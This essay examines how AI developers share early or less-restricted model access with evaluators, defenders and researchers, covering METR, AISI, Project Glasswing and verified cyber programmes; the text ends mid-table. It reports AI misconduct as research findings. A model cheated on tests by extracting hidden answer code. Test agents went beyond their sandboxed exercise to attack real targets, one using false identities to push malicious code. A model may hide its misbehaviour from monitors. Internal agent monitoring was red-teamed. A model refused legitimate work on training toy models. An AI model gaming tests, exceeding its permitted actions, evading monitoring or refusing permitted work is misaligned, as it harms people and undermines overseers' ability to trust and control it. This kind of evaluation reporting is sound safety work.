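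A committee of the US House of Representatives asked the companies to explain themselves. Intel answered that it had told only companies that could help protect users, and that it had not told the government because it had no sign that attackers were using the flaws. The first reason justifies telling the makers of operating systems, but Joyent could have protected users too. The second is weak, because early notice is meant to let people act before an attack. Intel also said that it had planned to brief the government before 9 January, but that the leak came first. Even by that account, the government would have had at most six days' notice, while some of Intel's customers had much longer.

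Published criteria would have required Intel to explain why it told some cloud companies and not others, but they would not have prevented this leak. A list as open as Xen's might not have kept the secret for seven months. Xen can tell about 75 organisations partly because its embargoes normally last about two weeks. A longer embargo needs a smaller group, but it also leaves everyone outside the group exposed for longer. Those outside do get the fix when the embargo ends, whereas the organisations that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing had no set date for access.

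## Outside evaluators and researchers

Xen's list gives early notice of a software flaw to people who can act on it, whereas outside evaluators get an AI model early because nobody yet knows its flaws. Many other researchers ask for access so they can use the model in their own work, for instance to write code or analyse data.

Outside evaluators and researchers need different kinds of access. Before release, an evaluator may need a version with reduced safeguards or a view of the model's internals. A chemist who uses a model for research needs an account that will still work next year, a high usage cap and safeguards that don't block legitimate questions. She would get little use from the ten days an evaluator might have with an unreleased model, and an evaluator couldn't use her free subscription to find out whether the model could help a poisoner.

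### From an open call to private agreements

In December 2024, OpenAI publicly invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* suggested that applicants build tests for dangerous abilities or demonstrate, under controlled conditions, a serious harm that the models then in wide use could not yet cause. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. OpenAI described the programme as an addition to its own testing and its work with professional testers. The programme's main attraction was that unknown researchers with good ideas could compete for a place.

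In 2026 the deepest access goes to a handful of organisations through private agreements. The best documented case is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how their staff used and monitored them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also let METR test some models before release, most recently Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to METR's list of its work. Researchers without such an agreement can mostly get credits and user accounts. These are useful for research but usually come with the public version of a model.

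### What the testers received

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the models OpenAI was then previewing. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version with reduced safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risks inside the company and told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved there. In its summary, METR does not say how long the testing or access lasted.

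Even with this much access, METR could not get a reliable measurement. It tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of software task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400) if it left those attempts out. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors, but it based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had given it.

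METR also explained why testing a model before release may soon be inadequate. It found the model's open misbehaviour reassuring because this meant OpenAI was catching such behaviour. A later model that misbehaved less might be safer, or it might have learned to hide its misbehaviour from the company's monitoring. A tester who sees only the model can't tell which, and METR thinks finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

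Two companies have allowed some of this. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. In the autumn, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent someone to do the same at OpenAI for three weeks. Both exercises found new weaknesses. METR (2026) says it also received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For another review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and supplied a draft of its internal review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

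The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, can also have safeguards removed. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. By contrast, according to one account in an online discussion among safety researchers, Apollo Research had no version of Claude Fable 5 without its strict filters on AI research in the summer of 2026. Apollo is a British organisation that looks for AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals.

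### The EU's rule on access

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how they can do so. Companies that sign the Code commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert explain in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI. Where appropriate, this includes access to internal components and versions without safeguards. Under an appendix to the Code, companies should provide access to the version with the fewest safeguards, but should also consider the risk to the model's security.

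The rule covers nearly everything METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it requires companies to give testers time for their work. But the Code doesn't define what is sufficient or appropriate, as Hurel and colleagues point out. A company could give a tester five days with a filtered model and call that sufficient, and the tester would have no agreed standard for disputing it. The rule is still more demanding than the American law on unapproved drugs, which a company can satisfy by publishing a policy of refusing everyone. A company that signs the Code and offers testers only the public version of a model would at least have to explain why nothing more was appropriate.

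### Testing a company that can end your access

A tester who offends a developer may not get early access to its next model. METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies and refusing donations from employees of frontier developers. But AI companies give it large amounts of free model usage, which it needs for evaluations and its own research and engineering.

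METR can test a closed model once the public has access to it, but needs the developer's permission before then. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone can download.

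The right to publish has improved since METR's first tests, though unevenly. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* describes the early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and research collaborations, and warns against calling it auditing. METR had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. In the early 2026 pilot, none of the four companies could veto the public report. Yet when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

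Any company could drop out of the pilot without the public hearing about it. If five companies joined such an exercise and the one with the worst results withdrew, the published report would look the same as if only four had taken part. Companies could also remove information about themselves, and METR disclosed a removal only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.

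METR admits that its need for good relations affected these choices. It objected to relatively few removals, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, including the unflattering finding that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started to run on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, though they could not have made such an operation very hard to stop. But a customer or government deciding which company to trust might have wanted the comparisons METR avoided, so a tester can publish honest findings and still be too cautious about what it leaves out.

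Testers also rely on employees who are willing to tell them where to look. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three had worked on the investigation into OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whose account is right, but if employees come to believe they could lose their jobs for being candid with a tester, the tester will learn less, even if its agreement with the company stays the same.

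### Which access brings which risk

Developers have reasons of their own to limit what testers get. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops and consulted 39 experts, with support from Google, to work out which security risks come with which kind of access. They rated a risk high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access would help but was not the main means of attack, and low if it would contribute only indirectly. These are some of their ratings, with a dash where they gave none:

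| What the tester can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and see outputs | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Read the internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Change the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See the training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| See earlier test results | – | Low | Medium | High |

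Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access. A tester who misused it could leave behind a change that affects later users, whereas someone who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards affects only that session. Reading the internals carries a high risk of theft because a tester may be able to copy them. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and it soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Prompting is among the safest kinds of access, but someone can still use the model's answers to train an imitation.

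The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and most of their examples did not involve outside testers. The matrix also has no separate row for a reduced-safeguard version, so METR's use of the "railfree" model would count mostly as sending prompts. But someone who stole METR's access to that version could do far more harm than someone who stole an ordinary customer's. METR itself classes login details for models without safeguards as sensitive, along with those for unreleased models.

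Hurel and colleagues recommend precautions for each risk. A developer can make access expire automatically and let testers see a model's internals only on secure machines from which they can't copy anything. It can also assess a tester's security before granting access. METR already takes similar steps, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

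Even so, METR had two close calls in 2026, which it later described publicly (METR, 2026). In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material built an app on a personal server, using AI to write the code. A fault silently disabled the login check, and an attacker got the app to reveal a key to publicly available models. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because the models' developer had provided the credits for free, so METR had no bill to alert it and no way to set a spending limit on the key.

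In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. At about the same time, METR had mistakenly put some data from sensitive models in a database that outsiders could have read by exploiting a bug. An independent security researcher told METR about the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public website from its internal systems. A smaller organisation with the same access would be as attractive to attackers and probably easier to breach.

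### When models under test acted on real systems

The RUSI report deals mainly with attackers and careless people. It gives little attention to the possibility that the model itself will do something its testers never intended, which happened within three months of the report's publication.

In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, running it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

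Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Since GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, Mythos 5 must have misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's long effort and later agents used what it had left behind. AISI's test was also unusually permissive, with the developers' filters off and the internet open. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. But other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

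AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The behaviour behind it had begun three days earlier, but nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI had described such settings in its report as common practice in testing frontier models. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

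A second testing organisation reported similar incidents on the same day as AISI (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). News also emerged that week that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes after the outside tester Irregular accidentally left it connected to the internet (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). METR reviewed its own evaluations and found no evidence of any similar attack.

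Before these incidents, the main worry was whether a tester could keep thieves and careless staff from exposing the model. Companies should now also ask whether a tester who gets a reduced-safeguard version can keep the model itself from reaching anyone else. AISI has decided that its staff must justify internet access each time, and it is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Precautions like these need specialist staff. METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, can hire them, but a small academic team with a good idea for a test probably can't.

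Small groups could instead run their tests on the developer's secure machines. That would save them the cost of containment, but the developer could watch the tests and learn what the testers were looking for. A government institute could host the tests without letting the developer watch, although AISI's experience shows that a government host can make mistakes too.

The incidents also raised the question of who checks the testers. AISI said it would ask METR for an independent review. METR has the right expertise, but AISI is one of its funders. Few organisations can do this work, so it is hard to find a reviewer with no connection to the organisation being reviewed.

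### Credits and seats for academic researchers

Most academic researchers need an account and someone to pay for it, not a model without safeguards. OpenAI offers them credits through one programme and ChatGPT accounts through another. Anthropic has credit schemes and has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific groups. Some universities hand out credits themselves, as Stanford does for Google's cloud services. Biologists who want fewer restrictions on sensitive work apply through a separate programme that verifies them first.

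Lavinda examined ten such programmes in September 2026. She expected their admission rules to contain hidden obstacles, such as a form that only a university official could sign, but found only three across all ten. The more common problem came after the award, in what she calls the *authorization gap* between getting access and getting permission from one's own institution to use it as intended. In eight or nine programmes, the public terms did not make clear that recipients could use their award as intended without further action by the institution. In between five and seven, the terms did not specify who was responsible if something went wrong.

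The figure of eight or nine should be read with caution because it includes unclear cases. Two separate AI-assisted readings of the documents classified only half the programmes the same way on this question. One reading found a definite obstacle in a single programme, and the other found none. Lavinda's university had still not cleared her own award when she published, which shows that such delays happen but not how often.

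It is still hard to judge from her results whether these schemes are fair. Seven of the ten programmes reported nothing about use or results, so a company that has given away 10,000 seats may not know how many scientists have ever logged in. The Pittsburgh antibody lottery would have looked far more successful if the hospitals had counted only the 450 winners and not the 125 who received the injection. As in that lottery, some winners are probably less likely than others to end up using what they were awarded. A university that already has a contract with the company and an office for reviewing AI tools can approve an award routinely. Elsewhere, the first researcher to win one may have to find out who can approve it while the award is already running out.

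Lavinda proposes that programmes report how many awards lead to real use, how long that takes, and whether the work is still going on after, say, 90 days. They should also record whether the institution has given permission and who is responsible for the people a researcher adds to an account. These measures would require few resources. Universities could help by publishing who decides on requests for permission, what evidence that person needs, and how long an answer should take.

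### Whether outside researchers will fall behind

Even researchers with accounts can use only the models a company gives them. The *access gap* is the difference between the models available to a company's staff and those available to outsiders. Some people in AI safety think this gap could become one of the main obstacles to safety research outside the companies. As AI does more of the research, people with the best models will get more done. If outsiders have much weaker models, they may be unable to keep up with the systems they are trying to make safe, and the companies' own staff will do most of the evaluation of those systems.

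The gap can arise in several ways. A company may never release its best model, or may release it months after its staff began using it. Safeguards may block outsiders' research, while employees use a version without them. Outsiders may not be able to afford as much usage, and they may not be able to adapt a model to their work as well as the company has adapted it to its own.

One rough projection from June 2026 tried to estimate the cost of delay alone. It used the AI Futures model, a forecast of how quickly AI might take over the work of developing AI. The figures give the number of times faster that software research would go with AI's help:

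| Date | Company staff | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

The same delay puts outsiders further behind as progress speeds up. Under a forecast of extremely rapid progress, insiders work about 1.4 times as fast in June 2028 as outsiders who are three months behind them, and 20 times as fast by May 2029. The outsiders' figures for 2028 are guesses. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because it measures software research, while many outside groups work on policy or conceptual questions, where AI helps less. If progress is slower, a three-month delay may be little more than a nuisance.

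When some people worried that companies would stop releasing their best models, others objected that companies need to sell better models to keep growing. The first group replied that a company could keep earning from existing models or find other ways to make money from its strongest ones. So far the objection has held up fairly well. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models to the public since June, and the gap between the public Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 comes mainly from safeguards.

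Researchers disagree about how much the safeguards hinder their work. In a discussion in the summer of 2026, one researcher reported that Claude Fable 5 refused to help with some work on training, even when it involved only toy models. Another had used it extensively for similar work without trouble. Researchers who test how well companies can control their AI systems complained about the filters on hacking. Some companies let people past their hacking and biology filters after checking who they are, but nobody in the discussion knew of such a programme for AI research.

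A more serious objection is that giving outsiders access also creates risks. They could leak trade secrets, or use a powerful model to speed up the developments that worry them. Some people who want to slow AI down are glad to see companies close off public access, though even they may make an exception for safety researchers. The added risk depends on how many people get in. If a company with 5,000 employees who can use a model admits 1,000 carefully chosen outsiders, it increases the number of people it has to trust by a fifth. Companies also have reason to build systems that are safe even if an employee is dishonest, and such systems would make it less risky to admit outsiders.

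Nobody has settled how many outside groups need this access. If three to five organisations do most of the valuable work, a company could admit them at little risk and close most of the gap that matters. If useful ideas could come from any of a hundred groups, admitting so few would leave out most of them, and the company would be choosing whose ideas get tried. Groups also can't easily prepare to qualify, because the conditions keep changing. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing for the importance of the software they looked after. Even perfect security would not have got a safety group in, though improving security might have seemed its best investment before Mythos Preview.

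## Project Glasswing: Anthropic chooses the defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. In the preceding weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had gone undetected for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to that machine. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and also worked out how to exploit many of them.

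Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and in June it estimated that this would take six to twelve months. It feared that some would release them without adequate safeguards, so it set up Project Glasswing to let the organisations behind the most important software find and fix the flaws in it first. Like Xen's list, the project gave a chosen group a head start on repairs, but its members were given a tool for finding flaws rather than told about them one at a time.

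### What the partners received

The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. Anthropic did not name the 40 or more other organisations, but said they build or maintain critical software. Members could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws and to stage trial attacks. Anthropic asked them to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Open-source maintainers outside the group could apply through a separate programme.

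Anthropic offered members up to $100 million in usage credits, or $500,000 each if 200 organisations shared them equally. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations to help maintainers, many of them volunteers, act on the results. The credits for running the model were worth up to 25 times that donation. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), but that fund also consists of credits for using Claude.

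The expansion of 2 June added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to about 200. The newcomers came from more than 15 countries and from industries that the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and health care. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among them. Even so, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

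A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to the partners who already had Mythos Preview (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The members' head start therefore lasted nine weeks for general use, but it continued for the hacking abilities that Fable's safeguards block.

### Counting the people an attack would harm

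In its June post, Anthropic explained that a successful attack on any partner's code "could be catastrophic", and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Persad and colleagues would call choosing partners this way selection by instrumental value, because an organisation gets the model for the sake of the people who rely on it. The criterion suits software because a vendor's fix protects all its customers, whereas a hospital that finds a flaw in a program it bought usually has to wait for the vendor to fix it.

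But the number of people an attack could harm is different from the number that access would protect. Suppose a large vendor has 100 million users and can already find 80% of the serious flaws in its code, while a small open-source project has 20 million users and can find 10%. With the new model, each would find 90%. Multiplying the users by the extra share of flaws found gives 10 million for the vendor and 16 million for the project, so the project should get access first. If its volunteers could fix only half of the extra flaws, its total would fall to 8 million and the vendor should go first. Anthropic's published criterion covers only the number of users, not how many flaws an organisation could find without the model or how many it could fix.

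Counting the people an attack could affect also favours large countries. Australia has fewer than 30 million people, so an attack on a bank that serves only Australians could not affect 100 million, even if it stopped most of the country's payments. Anthropic gave the 100 million figure for "most partners", which suggests it was not a strict minimum, but the company has not explained how it weighs the severity of an attack against the number of people affected.

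Other ways of choosing would have produced different lists. In June, Anthropic made security a condition of entry but did not rank applicants by it. Doing so could have put a well-defended clothing retailer ahead of a water company with old computers. Ranking by need would have favoured small hospitals and town utilities, which have the fewest in-house experts but mostly run software they can't repair. The credits kept price from deciding who could take part at first, but $125 per million tokens could later be too much for a project with no income.

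The influence of commercial ties is harder to assess. Anthropic did not list being a customer as a condition, but the launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell its models through their cloud services. They would have qualified without that connection, since an attack on any of them could harm hundreds of millions of people. Google also competes with Anthropic in building frontier models, so Anthropic was not only favoring its commercial allies. A commercial tie could have mattered more in a closer case, such as a choice between two banks of similar size.

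Outsiders can't examine the closer cases because Anthropic has published so little about them. It declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). In its posts on the project that spring, it did not explain its security requirements or how it had estimated the number of people at risk. It also did not report how many organisations it had refused or offer them a way to appeal. A full list of members might help thieves choose a target, though Xen publishes the names of organisations on its own list. Publishing the number of refusals and the reasons for them would carry hardly any such risk.

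### How large an advantage the members had

Restricting the model was justified only if it could do substantially more harm than models already available. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a step up from earlier frontier models, with significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the independent research group Epoch AI, separates finding a flaw from building an attack that uses it, two abilities that Anthropic had announced together.

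There is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually good at building attacks. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests into one index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

It is less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws. Newly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. That looks like a large improvement, but Anthropic did not report how much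 effort went into each search.

These findings are stronger evidence for keeping the model from the public than for a large benefit to Glasswing's members. The model's most certain advance was in the skill that an attacker needs. An organisation left out of Glasswing could still have used public models to look for flaws, and would probably have found many. But it would have had more false alarms than members did, because Mythos Preview can often prove that a flaw is real by building an attack on it. Epoch AI thinks this could save experts enough time to make a practical difference.

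### What happened to the flaws

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. The public can't tell how many of the partners' flaws have been fixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products quietly, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*.

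More is known about a parallel effort in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
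| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws, and 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without that review. Anthropic also did not yet have the capacity to report some of the confirmed flaws.

A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the number of fixes at only 217. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, had counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Another 4,866 had been reported but not marked fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic's figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. That figure is probably closer to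 the number of flaws repaired, though Anthropic has not made it easy to check against the ledger.

The choice of figure also affects whether progress seems to have stopped. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger than two months earlier. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws at the earlier date, so by Anthropic's measure maintainers had patched another 208 since then.

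Even the higher figure means that only 12% of the reported flaws had a known fix. In early June, 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported, or 6%, had one. The share has doubled since then, but the number of flaws without a known fix has roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Maintainers had received some of the recent reports only a few weeks earlier. A fix also protects people only after they install it.

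VulnCheck also argued that the danger had been exaggerated, since attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because the project aimed to find flaws before attackers could use them. Few would be exploited whether the project worked or the flaws had never mattered much.

### Whether fixing was the bottleneck

For open-source software, the main shortage was of people to check and repair flaws. In May, Anthropic reported that several maintainers were badly overstretched and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. In October, the company began offering free scans to projects that sign up, with their maintainers sorting through the results. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company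 could not check findings as fast as its models produced them. By then, it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything at once.

This moves some of the checking to the people with the least time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still awaited a verdict. Curl is an unusually hard test because experts and other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. But the severity ratings were unreliable elsewhere too. Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Severity ratings don't help a volunteer decide what to fix first if nine in ten reports are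 rated high or critical.

Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a product Anthropic sells to businesses, used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November in response to Anthropic's reports. The companies' flaws may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that an organisation with paid staff and a public model can patch more flaws than a volunteer with the best model.

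The criteria should therefore include an applicant's ability to fix flaws. Anthropic could ask how many serious flaws the applicant repaired in the previous three months, how long the repairs took and how many are still waiting. An applicant with a year's backlog would gain little from finding another thousand flaws. An important volunteer project would usually benefit more from a paid engineer, or from a checked report with a tested fix, than from access to the model. If Anthropic adopted the criterion without offering that help, it would favour rich companies and leave much of the software they depend on unrepaired.

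But a shortage of people to fix flaws does not justify limiting membership to a few organizations. Curl's backlog doesn't slow down a bank that has its own engineers and wants to search its own code. If such a bank meets the security requirements, Anthropic needs another reason to keep it out, such as the risk that each new member brings.

### Unauthorised use from the first day

That risk seemed to materialise immediately. Bloomberg reported that people got into Mythos Preview on launch day with help from someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and were still using the model regularly two weeks after the launch. They said they were curious, and Bloomberg reported that they had not used it for cyberattacks.

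Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond one vendor's systems or affected its own core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). If so, the damage was small. But a company can cut off intruders only after it notices them, and these users had about two weeks with a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

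*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, as saying that a leak was "bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at the member companies had access, and argued that each new member made a leak more likely. His general point is sound, but the access reportedly came through an Anthropic contractor rather than a Glasswing member, so this leak could have happened with half as many members. Stricter checks on Anthropic's own suppliers would have been a more direct remedy than refusing to admit another water company.

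### Whether a private company should choose

Anthropic's choices affected the safety of hundreds of millions of people who had no say in them. The company also had its own interests, since its partners could become valuable customers and the project brought it much publicity. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Even a company without such interests would lack some of the knowledge needed to choose well. A national agency is more likely to know which water company supplies the main hospitals, or which small firm's software runs half the country's power stations.

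These objections would be decisive if someone better placed to choose had been ready in April. Anthropic had a model that it believed could cause severe harm, and it expected competitors to catch up within months. It could release the model, keep it to itself or quickly choose some defenders to receive it. The programmer Simon Willison, who mentioned no stake in the project, concluded that the restriction sounded necessary. Searching for an ideal committee could have used up much of the head start. The first partners were also fairly safe choices, since almost any sensible criterion would include the makers of the main operating systems and browsers.

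Governments have legitimate authority to make these decisions but don't always make them well. In June, Anthropic disabled its two newest models for all customers to comply with a US government order about foreign users. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives protested that taking away good defensive tools without a good reason was dangerous, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). An American agency would also have little reason to put a foreign bank ahead of a domestic one, even if more people depended on the foreign bank. Governments don't necessarily explain their decisions, either. The public learned through the press that the White House had turned down about 70 companies.

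The need to act quickly justifies Anthropic's first choices much better than its later secrecy. By June, Anthropic had had two months to publish its criteria and the number of organisations it had refused. It could also have asked outsiders to review disputed cases. Such a review can be quick. Janssen's committee promised doctors an answer within five business days, and Janssen kept the final decision. Anthropic itself suggested at the launch that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be best suited to do this work "in the medium term".

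In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing, a closed group whose members it had picked, into a programme with three levels of access (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Security teams can now apply, but Anthropic still decides whether they qualify.

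## Verified access by application

Under verified access, a company publishes its conditions and anyone who thinks they meet them can apply. In contrast, Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing itself, and a bank it had not invited could do little except lobby. OpenAI started a verified access scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, and Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April. OpenAI also takes applications for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research.

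OpenAI made its case for open applications in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing. The company promised "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, and did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Glasswing had roughly 50 outside members. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refused fewer security requests and could look for flaws in a program without the source code, but at first only vetted organisations and researchers could use it. Willison (2026) pointed out that users still had to submit a further application to get OpenAI's best security tools.

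### What approval unlocks

By August, frontier models were refusing a high share of many defenders' requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). That month OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved users. In an internal test it completed 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. The standard model is therefore almost useless to defenders for that kind of work, but a criminal who got approved for GPT-5.6-Cyber would gain as much from it as a defender would.

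OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak. The table gives the tiers that OpenAI and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* described in late 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, sorting reported flaws, checking fixes |
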